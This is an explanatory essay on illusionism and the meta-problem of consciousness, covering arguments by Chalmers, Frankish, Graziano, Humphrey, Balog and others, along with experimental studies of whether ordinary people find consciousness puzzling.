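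Frankish says that if there is even a remote possibility of error, the anomalousness gives us a strong reason to infer that we are in error. That seems too strong. Suppose someone starts out thinking feelings are a thousand times likelier to be real than illusory. They should change their mind only if physical explanation would be more than a thousand times likelier to fail if feelings were illusory than if they were real. Balog, who starts from a similar position, thinks belief in qualia is at least as basic as belief in the external world, and says she would give up physicalism first if she had to choose. So the argument should have most effect on people who are already confident in physicalism and less sure about introspection.

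### Chalmers's advice to materialists

Chalmers is not an illusionist, but he has said since 1996 that "if I were a materialist, I would be an illusionist". He has more sympathy with the view than with most other kinds of materialism, partly because he takes seriously the debunking argument that if we can explain people's beliefs about consciousness without mentioning consciousness, we should doubt those beliefs. He also agrees with Frankish that an illusionist must hold the strong version of the view to dissolve the hard problem.

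His reason is that the hard problem does not depend on the features that weak illusionists reject. Suppose a weak illusionist persuades us that pain only seems to be intrinsic, ineffable and non-physical. Materialism would then be true, but we could still ask why there is something it is like to have a burnt hand. To stop that question from arising, an illusionist has to deny that there is anything it is like, or argue that the idea makes no sense.

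A materialist might try to avoid this by saying that "phenomenal consciousness" just means whatever causes our reports about consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness would then exist, and explaining it would be an easy problem. Chalmers still counts this as strong illusionism. He argues that if we ordinarily conceived of feelings as things defined by their causal role, people would not find consciousness so puzzling. So a theory on which only the causal role exists denies that there are feelings as we ordinarily conceive of them.

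Chalmers concedes that the choice between strong and weak illusionism depends partly on what we decide to call "phenomenal consciousness". He thinks some form of weak illusionism is almost certainly true, because we seem to see the whole visual field in full detail but do not. He rejects the strong version because he finds it obvious that people feel pain. He says a strong illusionist should admit to denying this, since feeling pain in the ordinary sense is having an experience. Frankish prefers to say that people do have pains but are wrong about their nature. Both agree that the strong illusionist denies the felt quality of pain, but they disagree about whether the word "pain" can still apply without it.

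### Graziano's milder illusionisms

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, uses "illusionism" more loosely, for any theory on which consciousness is not exactly what we think it is. He imagines a man, Bob, who looks at an apple and says he has a subjective experience of it. Bob can say this only if his brain contains that information, which Graziano calls a model. The brain's models are always simplified, so Bob's description of his experience will not exactly match whatever the model represents.

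Graziano compares the problem to a photograph of a house that someone has photocopied too many times. There probably is a real house, and we can try to work out what it looks like, but we should not conclude from the smudgy picture that it is three inches tall with blurred edges. He therefore prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion", and offers six hypotheses about what the brain's model depicts. The last column of the table applies Frankish's test of whether anything with a felt quality remains.

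| Hypothesis | What the model depicts | Strong or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Magical mind | a feeling that the brain produces | weak, if the model is inaccurate |
| Hard illusionism | nothing real | strong |
| Illusionist integrated information theory | how far the brain integrates information | strong |
| Illusionist global workspace theory | the brain's own global workspace | strong |
| Attention schema theory | attention | strong |
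| Deep illusionism | the brain's deep, selective processing of information, which includes the previous three | strong |

Graziano thinks hard illusionism is unlikely, because evolution probably would not have shaped brains to spend energy on a detailed model of nothing. He describes the last four hypotheses as subtler, and Chalmers had earlier listed him among the illusionists who had turned to a weak version. But strong illusionists need not say that the model depicts nothing. Frankish's quasi-phenomenal properties are real physical properties, just as attention is a real physical process. A theory is strong if nothing in it has a felt quality, and Graziano compares looking for where consciousness resides in the brain to looking for the part of a car where its "drive-around essence" lives. Frankish had already welcomed the word "caricature" for what introspection tells us, and kept "illusion"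 for the further judgement that we are acquainted with phenomenal properties.

Graziano believes that there are only two broad kinds of explanation of consciousness, magic and illusionism. He argues that if the brain produces a feeling, the feeling must then act on neurons, or the person could never know or say that he has it, and that nobody has found a mechanism for this. Dualists already face this difficulty, but a physicalist like Papineau does not, because he identifies the feeling with activity in neurons. To rule out this third kind of explanation, Graziano would need something like Frankish's argument that conservative realism is unstable.

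## Why consciousness seems impossible to explain

Frankish's "illusion problem" is to explain why people are so sure that their experiences have felt qualities. In 2018, Chalmers proposed a broader version, the "meta-problem", which is to explain why people think consciousness is hard to explain, whether or not they are right. People can work on it whatever they believe about feelings.

### Problem reports

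Chalmers calls remarks such as "I can't see how pain could be physical" problem reports. He calls the tendency to make them, or to think the same thing silently, a problem intuition. "My hand hurts" does not count, because the speaker isn't puzzled by anything. He sorts the intuitions into four main classes:

- Explanatory intuitions, such as the thought that a full account of what pain does would leave out how it feels.
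- Metaphysical intuitions, such as the thought that consciousness is not physical, or that it is a basic ingredient of the world.
- Knowledge intuitions, such as the thought that Mary learns something from her first tomato, or that we can hardly know what it is like to be a bat.
- Modal intuitions, which concern what is possible, such as the thought that zombies could exist or that one person's red could be another's green.

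The meta-problem is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense, because reporting that consciousness is puzzling is a function. To keep it easy, Chalmers looks for explanations that do not mention consciousness. People may find consciousness puzzling because they have noticed that it is, but nobody could complete that explanation without first solving the hard problem.

However, Chalmers thinks that people's thoughts about their feelings depend partly on the feelings themselves, so an account that leaves out consciousness could not fully explain those thoughts. He therefore sets the slightly easier task of explaining why people judge, as even a zombie might, that they have some special property that they know directly and cannot explain physically.

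Illusionists need to account for why consciousness seems impossible to explain, because they cannot show that something is an illusion without saying how the illusion arises. Realists need to account for it too because, if experience is real, people's judgements about it presumably reflect what it is like. Whatever brain process underlies experience should then play a large part in producing those judgements.

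Chalmers tests scientific theories of consciousness by whether they help explain why people find it puzzling. Global workspace theory makes a reasonable start, since people can plausibly report only information that is widely available in the brain, but this doesn't yet explain their puzzlement. Integrated information theory does worse. It implies that a computer simulation of a brain could have zero phi, the theory's measure of integrated information, and still say everything the person says, including that consciousness is a mystery. Phi therefore seems inessential to explaining why anyone says so.

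### Why beliefs do not seem mysterious

One simple explanation for why our minds don't seem physical to us is that we cannot observe our own neurons. In 1968 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong compared this to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and spectators seem to see a headless woman. Chalmers replies that the step from not seeing something to seeing it as absent still needs explaining. We don't take someone to be headless when another person blocks our view of their head. Most of us have no idea how a computer runs its programs, but the programs don't strike us as non-physical.

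Beliefs are an even better test of explanations for why consciousness seems mysterious. People cannot observe the neurons behind their belief that Paris is in France, and they know they have the belief without needing any evidence, yet it does not seem nearly as mysterious as a pain. Chalmers applies this test to a series of proposals and finds that most of them imply that beliefs should seem mysterious too.

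His own suggestion starts with colour. A tomato's surface reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, and an animal has little use for the details. The visual system can instead place colours on a few scales. The tomato then seems to have one simple quality, redness, whether or not its surface has that quality. The philosopher Derk Pereboom and others think introspection works in a similar way, marking similar mental states with the same simple quality, which seems to have nothing to do with neurons. A belief needs no such marker, because we can identify it by what it is about.

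Chalmers adds that we seem to be in direct contact with these qualities, and perhaps not with our beliefs. He concedes that this does more to describe what needs explaining than to explain it.

Researchers could test such ideas by building them into computer programs. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple program whose reports resemble human reports about experience in some respects. Most people would deny that such a simple program is conscious. Chalmers infers that if more sophisticated programs turn out the same way, we should be cautious about treating a machine's puzzlement about consciousness as a sign that it is conscious.

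### Simplified pictures of the mind

Dennett called consciousness a user illusion and compared it to the icons on a computer screen. A user can drag a file into a folder and get the right result, although there is no folder in the machine. Dennett thought that people similarly have a convenient and largely false picture of their own brains, and that this picture arose mainly to help them communicate. If he was right, the picture should be about as detailed as communication requires, and animals that communicate little about themselves should have little of the illusion. Chalmers objects that the analogy gives little guidance about how the illusion arises. Folder icons hide the machinery, but users do not come to believe that files are non-physical.

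Graziano's attention schema theory describes a more specific mechanism. Attention is a competition among signals in the brain, and the winning signals grow stronger and have more influence on thought, speech and action. Graziano argues that the brain can control this competition better if it has a constantly updated model of it, just as the brain uses a model of the arm to control the arm.

When Bob attends to an apple, his brain strengthens its signals about the apple. It also builds a simplified model of this process. The model leaves out neurons and synapses and depicts something like a mind taking hold of the apple, so Bob says that he has an experience of it.

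Graziano suggests deciding what a model in the brain represents with the same test we would use for the arm. With his eyes closed, Bob can say that he has a long appendage with a joint in the middle, and that it is up in the air. He cannot feel its bones and blood vessels in detail, and if he lost the arm he would probably still feel a phantom one. But his reports roughly match the arm and nearly always change when it moves, so we conclude that they come from a model of the arm. Graziano thinks attention passes the same test, because neurons can register it, it resembles what people say about awareness, and attention and awareness nearly always go together.

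There is good evidence that they do. In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a film and count how often the players passed a basketball. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. In a later study, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for signs of cancer missed a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added.

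A person can also attend to something without being aware of it. Robert Kentridge and colleagues studied a man with blindsight who did not consciously see targets in his blind field but responded better to them when a cue directed his attention to the right place. This is a problem for the view that attention and awareness are the same thing. Graziano can accept the finding because a model can be wrong about what it represents, as happens with a phantom arm.

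All of this also fits the simpler view that attention lets information into awareness. Graziano further claims that the model helps control attention, which implies that people should control it less well when they are unaware of what they are attending to.

Evidence of that would still not answer Chalmers's objection that Graziano hardly explains why a model of attention should make awareness seem non-physical. The brain's model of the arm leaves out the muscles, yet this doesn't make arms seem non-physical. Chalmers also doubts that the model represents attention specifically. We find unconscious perception a strange idea at first, which suggests to him that the model represents perception in general.

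### Humphrey's useful invention

According to Graziano, the model is useful because it helps the brain control attention. The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that sensations seem magical because this makes life seem worth living. *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention* (Marcinčinová, 2024) sets out Humphrey's theory, which begins with animals that reacted to a stimulus according to whether it was good or bad for them. Over evolution, these reactions came to take place inside the brain instead of in the body's movements.

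The signals could then loop between sensory and motor areas, which prolonged activity that would otherwise have ended at once. Humphrey calls the resulting stable pattern an ipsundrum. An animal that monitors this pattern has the impression of a sensation that fills a "thick moment" of time and has a quality unlike anything physical.

Humphrey argues that selection favoured this impression because animals that enjoy existing want to go on living, as well as having an instinct to survive. They come to feel they have a self worth preserving. They also project their sensations onto the world, so that blackness seems to belong to the night sky, which makes the world more worth exploring.

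Humphrey draws on the case of H.D., who was blind from childhood and had an eye operation in her twenties. Afterwards she could recognise objects and was learning to find her way around by sight, but she insisted that she was still blind, and she became depressed. He concludes that the operation had restored her ability to perceive objects but not the sensations that matter most to people.

One patient cannot support much of this theory, and an operation that restored less than she had hoped might have depressed anyone. It is also unclear what the impression of something non-physical adds. An animal could enjoy the sun on its back, and want to live to enjoy it again, without finding the enjoyment mysterious. Frankish has suggested that the illusion is probably a by-product of introspection and has no function.

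Humphrey now avoids the word "illusion" and calls his view phenomenal surrealism. He says that sensations represent how a creature feels about what is happening to it, and that the brain makes no mistake in representing this.

### Wanting to be understood

In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) trace the puzzle to a strong desire to be understood by others. They argue that humans evolved this desire, perhaps because it helped small bands cooperate and helped babies win care from adults other than their parents. People invented mime, pictures and words to satisfy it.

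But words can carry only a tiny part of an experience. The optic nerve transmits roughly 10 million bits a second, while someone reading at a normal speed takes in about 190, some 50,000 times less. On this account, people want an explanation of experience to convey all of it, and because no explanation could, they feel that something must be beyond explanation.

Fernando and colleagues were responding to a proposal by the philosopher Andy Clark and others, who think the brain works by guessing the causes of its sensory signals. On their account, an animal that hesitated over the redness of a predator's beak might die, so the brain holds such guesses with great confidence. People later learned to doubt whether a beak was really there, but not whether they were seeing red, so they came to treat the redness as a mysterious thing in its own right.

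Fernando and colleagues object that this does not explain why anyone would want to talk about redness. They describe Joseph, a deaf boy who, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, reached age eleven without any language. In their view, people in his position do not think about qualia, although their brains still make guesses about what they see.

The proposal explains fairly well why experience seems indescribable, but not why it seems non-physical. No description of a forest mentions every leaf, yet nobody concludes from this that forests are beyond science. Fernando and colleagues reject Dennett's view that there is nothing more to seeing pink than judging that one sees it. They say that explaining people's motives neither proves nor disproves that there is an explanatory gap.

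### An illusion that is hard to doubt

Illusionists have to explain both how the illusion arises and why it is so hard to doubt. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after we measure them, but we easily accept that they are equal. People also accept fairly easily that tomatoes lack the simple red quality they seem to have. They find it much harder to accept that a burn lacks its painful quality. The French philosopher François Kammerer calls the problem of explaining this resistance the illusion meta-problem.

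Kammerer's answer is that people normally think of an illusion of something as a state that affects them just as really perceiving it would, although the thing is not there. If someone correctly perceives their own pain, one of the ways it affects them is that they are in pain. An illusion of pain would then have to include pain, so the idea that pain is an illusion seems incoherent. Chalmers agrees that people often argue like this, but he thinks there must be a deeper reason for their resistance, because they are just as reluctant to accept that nobody has any experiences, a claim that does not mention illusions.

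Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, argues that both the illusion and the resistance arise from judgements that we cannot check. Someone who judges that a tomato is red can look again, and may withdraw the judgement if it now looks orange. But if they judge only that the tomato *seems* red to them, looking again does not test the judgement, because the tomato may have seemed red then and seem orange now. They would have to inspect the brain process that classified their sensory state, which introspection does not reveal. Shabasson suggests that judgements seem infallible when we have neither the means nor the inclination to check them.

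He adds that nobody can judge something to be true while believing they have no reason to think so. A person looking at a tomato therefore has a judgement that seems certain and must have some basis, but they cannot observe the process that produced it. So they unconsciously infer that they are directly acquainted with a quality that justifies the judgement, though according to Shabasson no such quality exists.

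Shabasson thinks the intuition comes from a part of the brain that works independently of our reasoning, so his theory predicts that evidence will have little effect on it. A brain scan that revealed a mistake might change what someone believes about their experience, but it would still seem to them that they couldn't be wrong about it. He also suggests why we never evolved a way to check. The process that classifies sensory states is probably reliable, so a checking system would have used energy and time for little benefit. He admits that this account of the intuition's origin is speculative.

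Beliefs are also a difficulty here. "I believe that Paris is in France" seems nearly certain too, and introspection does not show how the brain arrived at it, yet people do not infer that the belief has a special inner quality. Shabasson might reply that people can check what they believe by watching how they act, but they can check whether they are in pain the same way.

### Do ordinary people see a problem?

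These proposals would have much less to explain if most people did not find consciousness puzzling. Chalmers assumes for now that they do, and he has called for research to test this.

In the best-known experiment, Sytsma and Machery (*Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, 2009) asked philosophers and non-philosophers whether a simple robot called Jimmy could see red or feel pain. Most philosophers said it could do neither. Non-philosophers also tended to deny that it felt pain, but they generally agreed that it saw red.

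Sytsma (2018) notes in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* that philosophers often say we should believe in phenomenal consciousness because it is obvious before we have any theory. If so, ordinary people should classify mental states roughly as philosophers do. Sytsma and Machery concluded that they do not, and that ordinary people connect subjective experience with whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant.

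Chalmers thinks the result shows only that "see red" is ambiguous. It can mean having an experience or just detecting a colour, as a camera does, whereas "pain" more readily suggests a feeling. One reply is that an ambiguous phrase should split people's answers into two clusters, which early data did not show. Chalmers takes no position on whether most people have a general concept of phenomenal consciousness. He thinks they have concepts of particular experiences, such as pain, and that these are enough to raise the most common puzzles.

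Sytsma and Fischer, in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, looked for the general concept in everyday language. They found that outside academic writing, people mostly use "experience" for knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events.

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz asked about the central intuitions directly. Paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated whether activity in a certain brain region "fully explained" pain, and whether pain was "just" that activity. The table shows how many agreed in three of the four studies.

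| Participants | What they read first | Brain activity fully explains pain | Pain is just brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | brain-scan findings about pain | 81% | 79% |
| 64 | the same findings, part of them, or nothing | 81% | 77% |
| 60 | similar findings, and a statement that the question is controversial | 47% | 57% |

The group of 58 agreed about equally with the claims that pain is brain activity and that water is H2O. The group of 64 agreed more strongly with the claim about water. Of the 60 people who read that the question was controversial, only 15 gave reasons that expressed a problem intuition, such as that pain is more than brain activity. Others complained about the state of brain science. The independent coders agreed only weakly with Díaz about how to classify these reasons.

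The fourth study combined each of its 119 participants' answers to several questions into one score. By that measure, 41 per cent leaned towards seeing a problem, 48 per cent leaned against and 11 per cent were in the middle. People who rated the science as good or complete were less likely to see a problem. How reflective they were, or how much they attended to their feelings, made no significant difference. Díaz concludes that few people have problem intuitions, and that those who do are reacting to weaknesses in the science and not to the nature of consciousness.

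The studies show that the intuitions are far from universal. But 41 per cent is a large minority, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. Some participants may also have agreed that brain activity "fully explains" pain when they meant only that it causes pain.

The claim about where the intuitions come from is less secure. People who already believe that pain is more than brain activity may think less of research that seems to imply otherwise. Díaz checked whether attention to one's own experience could explain the link and found no sign that it does. But the test questions were about emotions, such as whether one can feel close to someone in silence, and they are a poor measure of how closely people attend to the feel of a burn. *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* raises serious doubts about whether experiments in this field measure what they are supposed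 to.

In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the robot study across cultures and argued that the philosophers' concept is not widespread. In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues asked people in six populations which traits would survive death. People were more likely to say that knowledge and desires would survive than that bodily states would, but most answers were not dualist. A 2013 study, however, found cross-cultural support for intuitive dualism. Neither of the dualism studies settles the question about experience, because someone can think that the mind dies with the body and still wonder how a brain could produce pain.

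In the 2020 survey of philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 30 per cent took the opposite view. On theories of consciousness, 33 per cent favoured functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles. Dualism was favoured by 22 per cent, the identity theory by 13 per cent, panpsychism by 8 per cent and eliminativism by 5 per cent. Since dualists and panpsychists make up only 30 per cent, many of the philosophers who think there is a hard problem probably expect consciousness to turn out to be physical.

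### Whether a solution would settle anything

White (2021) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier* that learning exactly how the brain produces problem reports would not decide between the main positions, although illusionists hope it would count in their favour. A dualist can say that non-physical experiences help produce the reports. A physicalist who believes in feelings can say that the experiences are brain states that we think about in a way that makes them seem non-physical. An eliminativist can say that introspection represents experiences that do not exist. All three would expect people to say that consciousness is hard to explain, and White sees no way to choose between them without already taking a side on the hard problem.

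White also rejects Chalmers's reasons for ruling out some of these positions. He argues that weak illusionism might correctly explain why people make problem reports even if, as Chalmers says, it leaves the hard problem unsolved. He answers the objection that a brain without feelings could have produced the same reports by arguing that evidence does not count against either of two theories that explain it equally well.

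Sękowski and Rorot (2021), in *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what intuitions are. If intuitions are ordinary opinions, people's conviction that consciousness is non-physical is nothing special, which is close to what illusionists say. But if people have privileged access to their own minds, their intuitions are much better evidence, which favours realism. So people's views about intuitions largely determine what they will conclude from any solution to the meta-problem.

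White counts a solution as shedding significant light on the hard problem only if it rules out one of the three positions, though he allows that Chalmers may have meant something weaker. Finding the mechanism behind people's reports could still count against a particular theory, such as integrated information theory if phi had nothing to do with those reports. It could also make feelings seem unnecessary for explaining what people say. White replies that people have other reasons to believe in feelings, because they can attend to the experiences themselves.

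## Whether we could be wrong about being conscious

Scientists may one day explain in full why people say that consciousness is hard to explain, without appealing to consciousness. Illusionists think this would remove our reason to believe that experiences have felt qualities. Critics often reply that nobody could be wrong about having such experiences, because anyone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain.

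### The debunking argument

A debunking argument undermines a belief by showing how people came to hold it. If a man believes that his neighbour is at home because there is a light in her window, and then learns that a timer turns it on every evening, the light no longer gives him a reason to think she is there, though she may be. Richard Joyce similarly argues that we have moral beliefs because of evolutionary pressures, and concludes that those beliefs are not justified.

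Chalmers formulates a debunking argument about consciousness:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If our beliefs have an explanation of that kind, they are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The second premise rests on the idea that if consciousness has nothing to do with why we believe in it, the belief is true only by luck, if it is true at all. The conclusion is weaker than illusionism, since an unjustified belief can be true, but anyone who accepted the conclusion would have little reason to keep believing in felt qualities.

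Nobody has yet found the explanation that the first premise mentions. Chalmers doesn't rest his case on this, because he expects scientists to explain people's intuitions about consciousness. But he thinks that explaining an intuition, which a person's zombie twin would share, differs from explaining a belief. When someone with a burnt hand thinks about the pain, he argues, the pain itself is part of the belief. An explanation that leaves out the pain therefore explains only the intuition, and only beliefs can be justified or unjustified. This gives realists a consistent way to reject the first premise, but it will not persuade an illusionist, who denies that any felt pain exists to be part of the belief.

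Chalmers also doubts that a belief about experience needs the right sort of cause to be justified. He thinks we know our experiences by acquaintance, an immediate awareness of them. On this view, someone in pain can be justified in believing they are in pain, whatever caused the belief. But a zombie would also say it was acquainted with its pains, and it would be wrong. In an exchange with Katalin Balog, Frankish objected that acquaintance is wholly unexplained.

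### Beliefs about tables

Chalmers's remaining reply is that the argument uses "independent" in different senses. An explanation of a belief might be independent of the thing believed in, such as a table, in any of these ways:

- **Descriptive:** the explanation doesn't mention the table.
- **Modal:** everything in the explanation could have happened without the table.
- **Causal:** the table plays no part in causing what the explanation describes.
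- **Constitutive:** the table neither makes up anything in the explanation nor consists of anything in it.

A neuroscientist could explain why a woman believes there is a table in front of her by describing only what happens in her brain, and the same things could happen there during a hallucination. Her belief is still justified, because a table caused it. A physicist might mention only particles in explaining her belief, but it is still justified if those particles make up the table.

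So descriptive and modal independence do not debunk a belief, but causal and constitutive independence together might, because the belief would then be like the man's belief about his neighbour, whose presence has nothing to do with the timer. A successful explanation of people's intuitions would guarantee only that they can be explained without mentioning consciousness. To debunk the beliefs, an illusionist would also have to show that experience is neither a cause nor a part of the process that produces them.

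This is Chalmers's best reply, because it would work for any subject and does not require special access to the mind. It is of little use to epiphenomenalists, who think experience causes nothing, but realizationists can use it, since they think experience realizes the mechanisms behind our reports.

Physicalists who believe in felt qualities can use it as well. Balog points out in *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023) that if pain is a brain process, a neuroscientific explanation may refer to pain without using the word. She also argues that nobody could explain our beliefs about experience in neutral terms. She imagines yogis who can think directly about some of their brain states just by being in them, although those states do not feel like anything. Described neutrally, the yogis' concepts seem to work as our concepts of experience do, yet the yogis would not find their states mysterious.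 She concludes that only consciousness can explain why we find ours mysterious. This is less convincing than her point about neuroscience, because a more detailed neutral description might reveal a difference between the yogis and us.

### A strange coincidence

Chalmers admits that his replies leave some discomfort, and turns it into another argument for illusionism:

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
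2. If there is such an explanation, and our intuitions are correct, their correctness is a coincidence.
3. Their correctness is not a coincidence.
4. So our intuitions are not correct.

It no longer helps to say that pain is part of our beliefs or that acquaintance justifies them, because this argument is about intuitions and has no premise about justification. The comparison with tables does help, because if experience causes the intuitions, or is part of the process that produces them, it is no accident that they are true.

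Still, if zombies are possible, the whole process could have taken place without any experience. Chalmers says it then seems lucky that we do not live in a zombie world, or in one where the processes that go with pain here produce pleasure. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the point more harshly about epiphenomenalist dualism. He wrote that if it is true, the physical Chalmers types papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and the papers happen to be right "by a separate and additional miracle".

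Chalmers answers that our true beliefs about tables are not lucky merely because we could hallucinate a table, and that any belief governed by laws of nature may involve some luck. But he concedes that consciousness is a harder case, because the structure of the brain's processes seems to explain nearly everything about our intuitions, and those processes seem able to occur without experience. The argument from luck has much less force against a physicalist like Papineau, who holds that the processes could not have occurred without the experience, though he then has to defend the claim that the two are identical.

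### The hard meta-problem

Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what would remain to be explained if we could explain all our intuitions about consciousness in neutral terms. The obvious answer is consciousness itself, but this raises what he calls the hard meta-problem of what could justify our continued confidence in consciousness once we have explained away every intuition in its favour. He thinks an answer would need elaborate metaphysics, probably either a non-physical mind or a mysterious inner subjectivity, and that it would be far simpler to accept illusionism and conclude that the meta-problem was the only problem.

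This is a fair challenge to Chalmers, who makes the kind of appeal to acquaintance that Frankish has in mind. Balog's physicalism seems to provide a simpler answer. If the explanation of our intuitions refers to experiences in neural terms, it has not explained the experiences away. Frankish would then have to rely on his argument that physicalists cannot consistently believe in felt qualities. His challenge also assumes that our confidence that we are conscious depends on intuitions we could explain away, but many of his opponents think that being in pain is itself the evidence.

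### Seeming to be in pain

Someone who hallucinates a tree is wrong about the garden, but something tree-like does appear to them. Pain seems to leave no room for this kind of mistake. If it seems to me that my hand hurts terribly, it would be odd for a doctor to reassure me that it only seems to hurt. John Searle wrote that "where consciousness is concerned, the existence of the appearance is the reality". Galen Strawson argues similarly that to seem to feel pain is already to feel it, so that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience. As an argument against illusionism, this becomes:

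1. Where experience is concerned, there is no gap between appearance and reality. If someone seems to feel pain, they feel pain.
2. People sometimes seem to feel pain.
3. So people sometimes feel pain.
4. If illusionism is true, people only seem to feel pain and never do.
5. So illusionism is false.

Here, feeling pain means having an experience with a felt quality. Illusionists accept that people seem to feel pain in this sense, since they try to explain why people seem to. So they have to reject the first premise or say that "seem" changes meaning.

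Illusionists usually say that when we seem to be conscious, we are inclined to believe that we are. Similarly, a woman who says "It seems the trains are late" is telling us what she is inclined to believe, not reporting a sensation of lateness. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, explains illusion in a similar way. To be under the illusion of perceiving something is to react as if one really perceived it, which includes being disposed to believe that it is real. On this account, a person with a burnt hand seems to feel pain because the brain represents its own state as having a felt quality and produces the corresponding judgements and reactions, without a second, inner pain having to appear to anyone.

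Chalmers thinks illusionism is wrong, but he agrees that this makes it coherent. For example, we have the impression that we see the whole visual field in full detail. That impression is a false judgement about experience, and we can make it without having a fully detailed experience. Illusionists extend this account to all experience.

Many people will still feel that the reply leaves something out, because being disposed to make judgements doesn't sound much like the pain of a burnt hand. Chalmers says that illusionists need to explain how having a mind without phenomenal consciousness could be like *this*, and that explaining our judgements seems to miss the point. An illusionist can answer that our sense that something has been left out is one of the judgements to be explained.

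### The realist dilemma

Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, calls the first premise of the argument No-Gap and thinks the dispute over it has reached an impasse. If No-Gap is true in the sense realists intend, illusionism is impossible, but if illusionism is possible, No-Gap may be false. Each side can reject the other's starting point, so a realist must give an independent reason to believe No-Gap before using it against an illusionist.

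One possible reason to think we couldn't be wrong about being conscious comes from the philosopher Anna Giustina, who distinguishes two kinds of introspection. In reflective introspection, we classify an experience, for example as a pain. Giustina argues that there must also be a primitive kind that uses no concepts. We get our concepts of experiences by having the experiences, so if we needed the concepts to notice the experiences, we could never acquire any. Since primitive introspection involves no judgement, she thinks it cannot be mistaken.

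Illusionists reply with a story that Beghetto takes from Derk Pereboom, who got it from Christopher Hill. A new student, blindfolded during a fraternity prank, expects his friend to touch him with a knife. The friend uses an icicle, and the student screams, thinking he feels pain. Giustina can say that he felt only cold and wrongly judged that it was pain. But an illusionist thinks such judgements are all there is to seeming to feel pain, so this explanation assumes the disputed distinction between seeming to feel pain and judging that one does.

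The example shows at most that people can mistake one feeling for another, which does not imply that they could be wrong about having any feelings at all. People confuse colours in poor light, but this gives us little reason to think they never see anything.

Beghetto then asks in what sense primitive introspection is supposed to be infallible. It might be infallible only in practice, like a logician so expert that she never makes a mistake, although she conceivably could. In that case, an experience and our introspection of it are separate, and one could in principle occur without the other. Beghetto argues that this is true in our world too, since it concerns what introspection is, and this is the possibility that illusionists need.

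If introspection is instead infallible in principle, Beghetto argues, it cannot give us knowledge, because getting something right requires a standard that one could fail to meet. This is the weaker half of the dilemma. Nobody can think "I exist" and be wrong, yet the thought is true, and people seem to know it. A realist could say the same of "I am having an experience."

Even if the dilemma succeeds, it shows only that realists cannot prove illusionism impossible. Nobody can prove that the external world isn't an elaborate dream either, but few people take that as a reason to believe it is one.

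### Balog's case from the armchair

Balog thinks we can reject illusionism without consulting any science. Her argument relies on her version of the phenomenal concept strategy, in which the concept we apply to a present pain contains that pain. If so, we cannot have the thought without the pain, but illusionism requires that we can.

Balog suggests that illusionism seems coherent only because illusionists describe it from the outside, in terms of brains that misrepresent their own states. In the first person, someone with a burnt hand would have to say "I am aware of this pain, but it does not exist", which is absurd. She compares the two versions to "water is not H2O" and "water is not water". The first does not look absurd, but since water is H2O, both sentences make the same false claim.

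She also appeals to Descartes, who thought he could doubt everything except that he was thinking. She argues that if I could be wrong about which thought I am having now, I could not trust any reasoning based on it. She takes experience to be equally certain.

An illusionist would object to the translation. Frankish says that the state a person in pain is aware of exists but lacks the felt quality it seems to have. That may be hard to believe, but it does not have the form "water is not water". An illusionist will also reject the claim that the concept contains a felt experience, so Balog has not escaped Beghetto's impasse. But she has explained why a realist who accepts her account of concepts should not be troubled by the mere suggestion that introspection might be wrong.

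Balog's other objection, which does not depend on that account, is that if felt qualities have never existed, it is unclear how anyone acquired a concept of them. People can form the concept of a unicorn by combining the concepts of a horse and a horn, but the concept of how a burn feels does not seem to have parts. Either the concept refers to a quality that nothing has ever had, which would be a miracle, or it refers to nothing and is "meaningless mental junk".

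Frankish concedes that explaining the content of these concepts is a major challenge, but he suspects that they have more structure than they appear to. Since people with pain asymbolia do not mind their pains, perhaps the ordinary concept of pain has an emotional part that theirs lacks. He also thinks that a concept that refers to nothing could still help people keep track of how things affect them. At present this is a plan for an explanation, as he more or less admits, and illusionists still have to provide the explanation itself. Realists do not face this problem in the same form, because they can say that we get the concept of pain from pain.

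### More certain than any premise

The English philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. Here is one hand, he said, and here is another, so there are external things. His point was that he was more certain of his hands than of any premise in the sceptic's argument. Chalmers considers an argument of this kind the best one against illusionism:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
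2. If illusionism is true, no one feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

Frankish would deny the second premise, since he thinks we feel pain but misunderstand it. Chalmers thinks illusionists should deny the first, because granting that we feel pain in the way that seems obvious to us would bring back the hard problem.

Illusionists can reply that the argument begs the question, and that their theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers accepts the prediction, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious. He admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side of this exchange, and that it is easy to sympathise with the debunker against the realist's "foot-stamping", but he still thinks the realist is right.

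According to *How can you be so sure?* (2022), the Moorean argument fails because its defenders cannot show that its crucial premise has the kind of support they need. One weakness seems to lie in the comparison with Moore, whose belief that he has hands we normally explain partly by his having them. If scientists could explain our certainty that we feel pain without giving felt pain any role, that certainty would count for less. So the Moorean argument seems to need an answer to the debunking argument, such as the one about tables.

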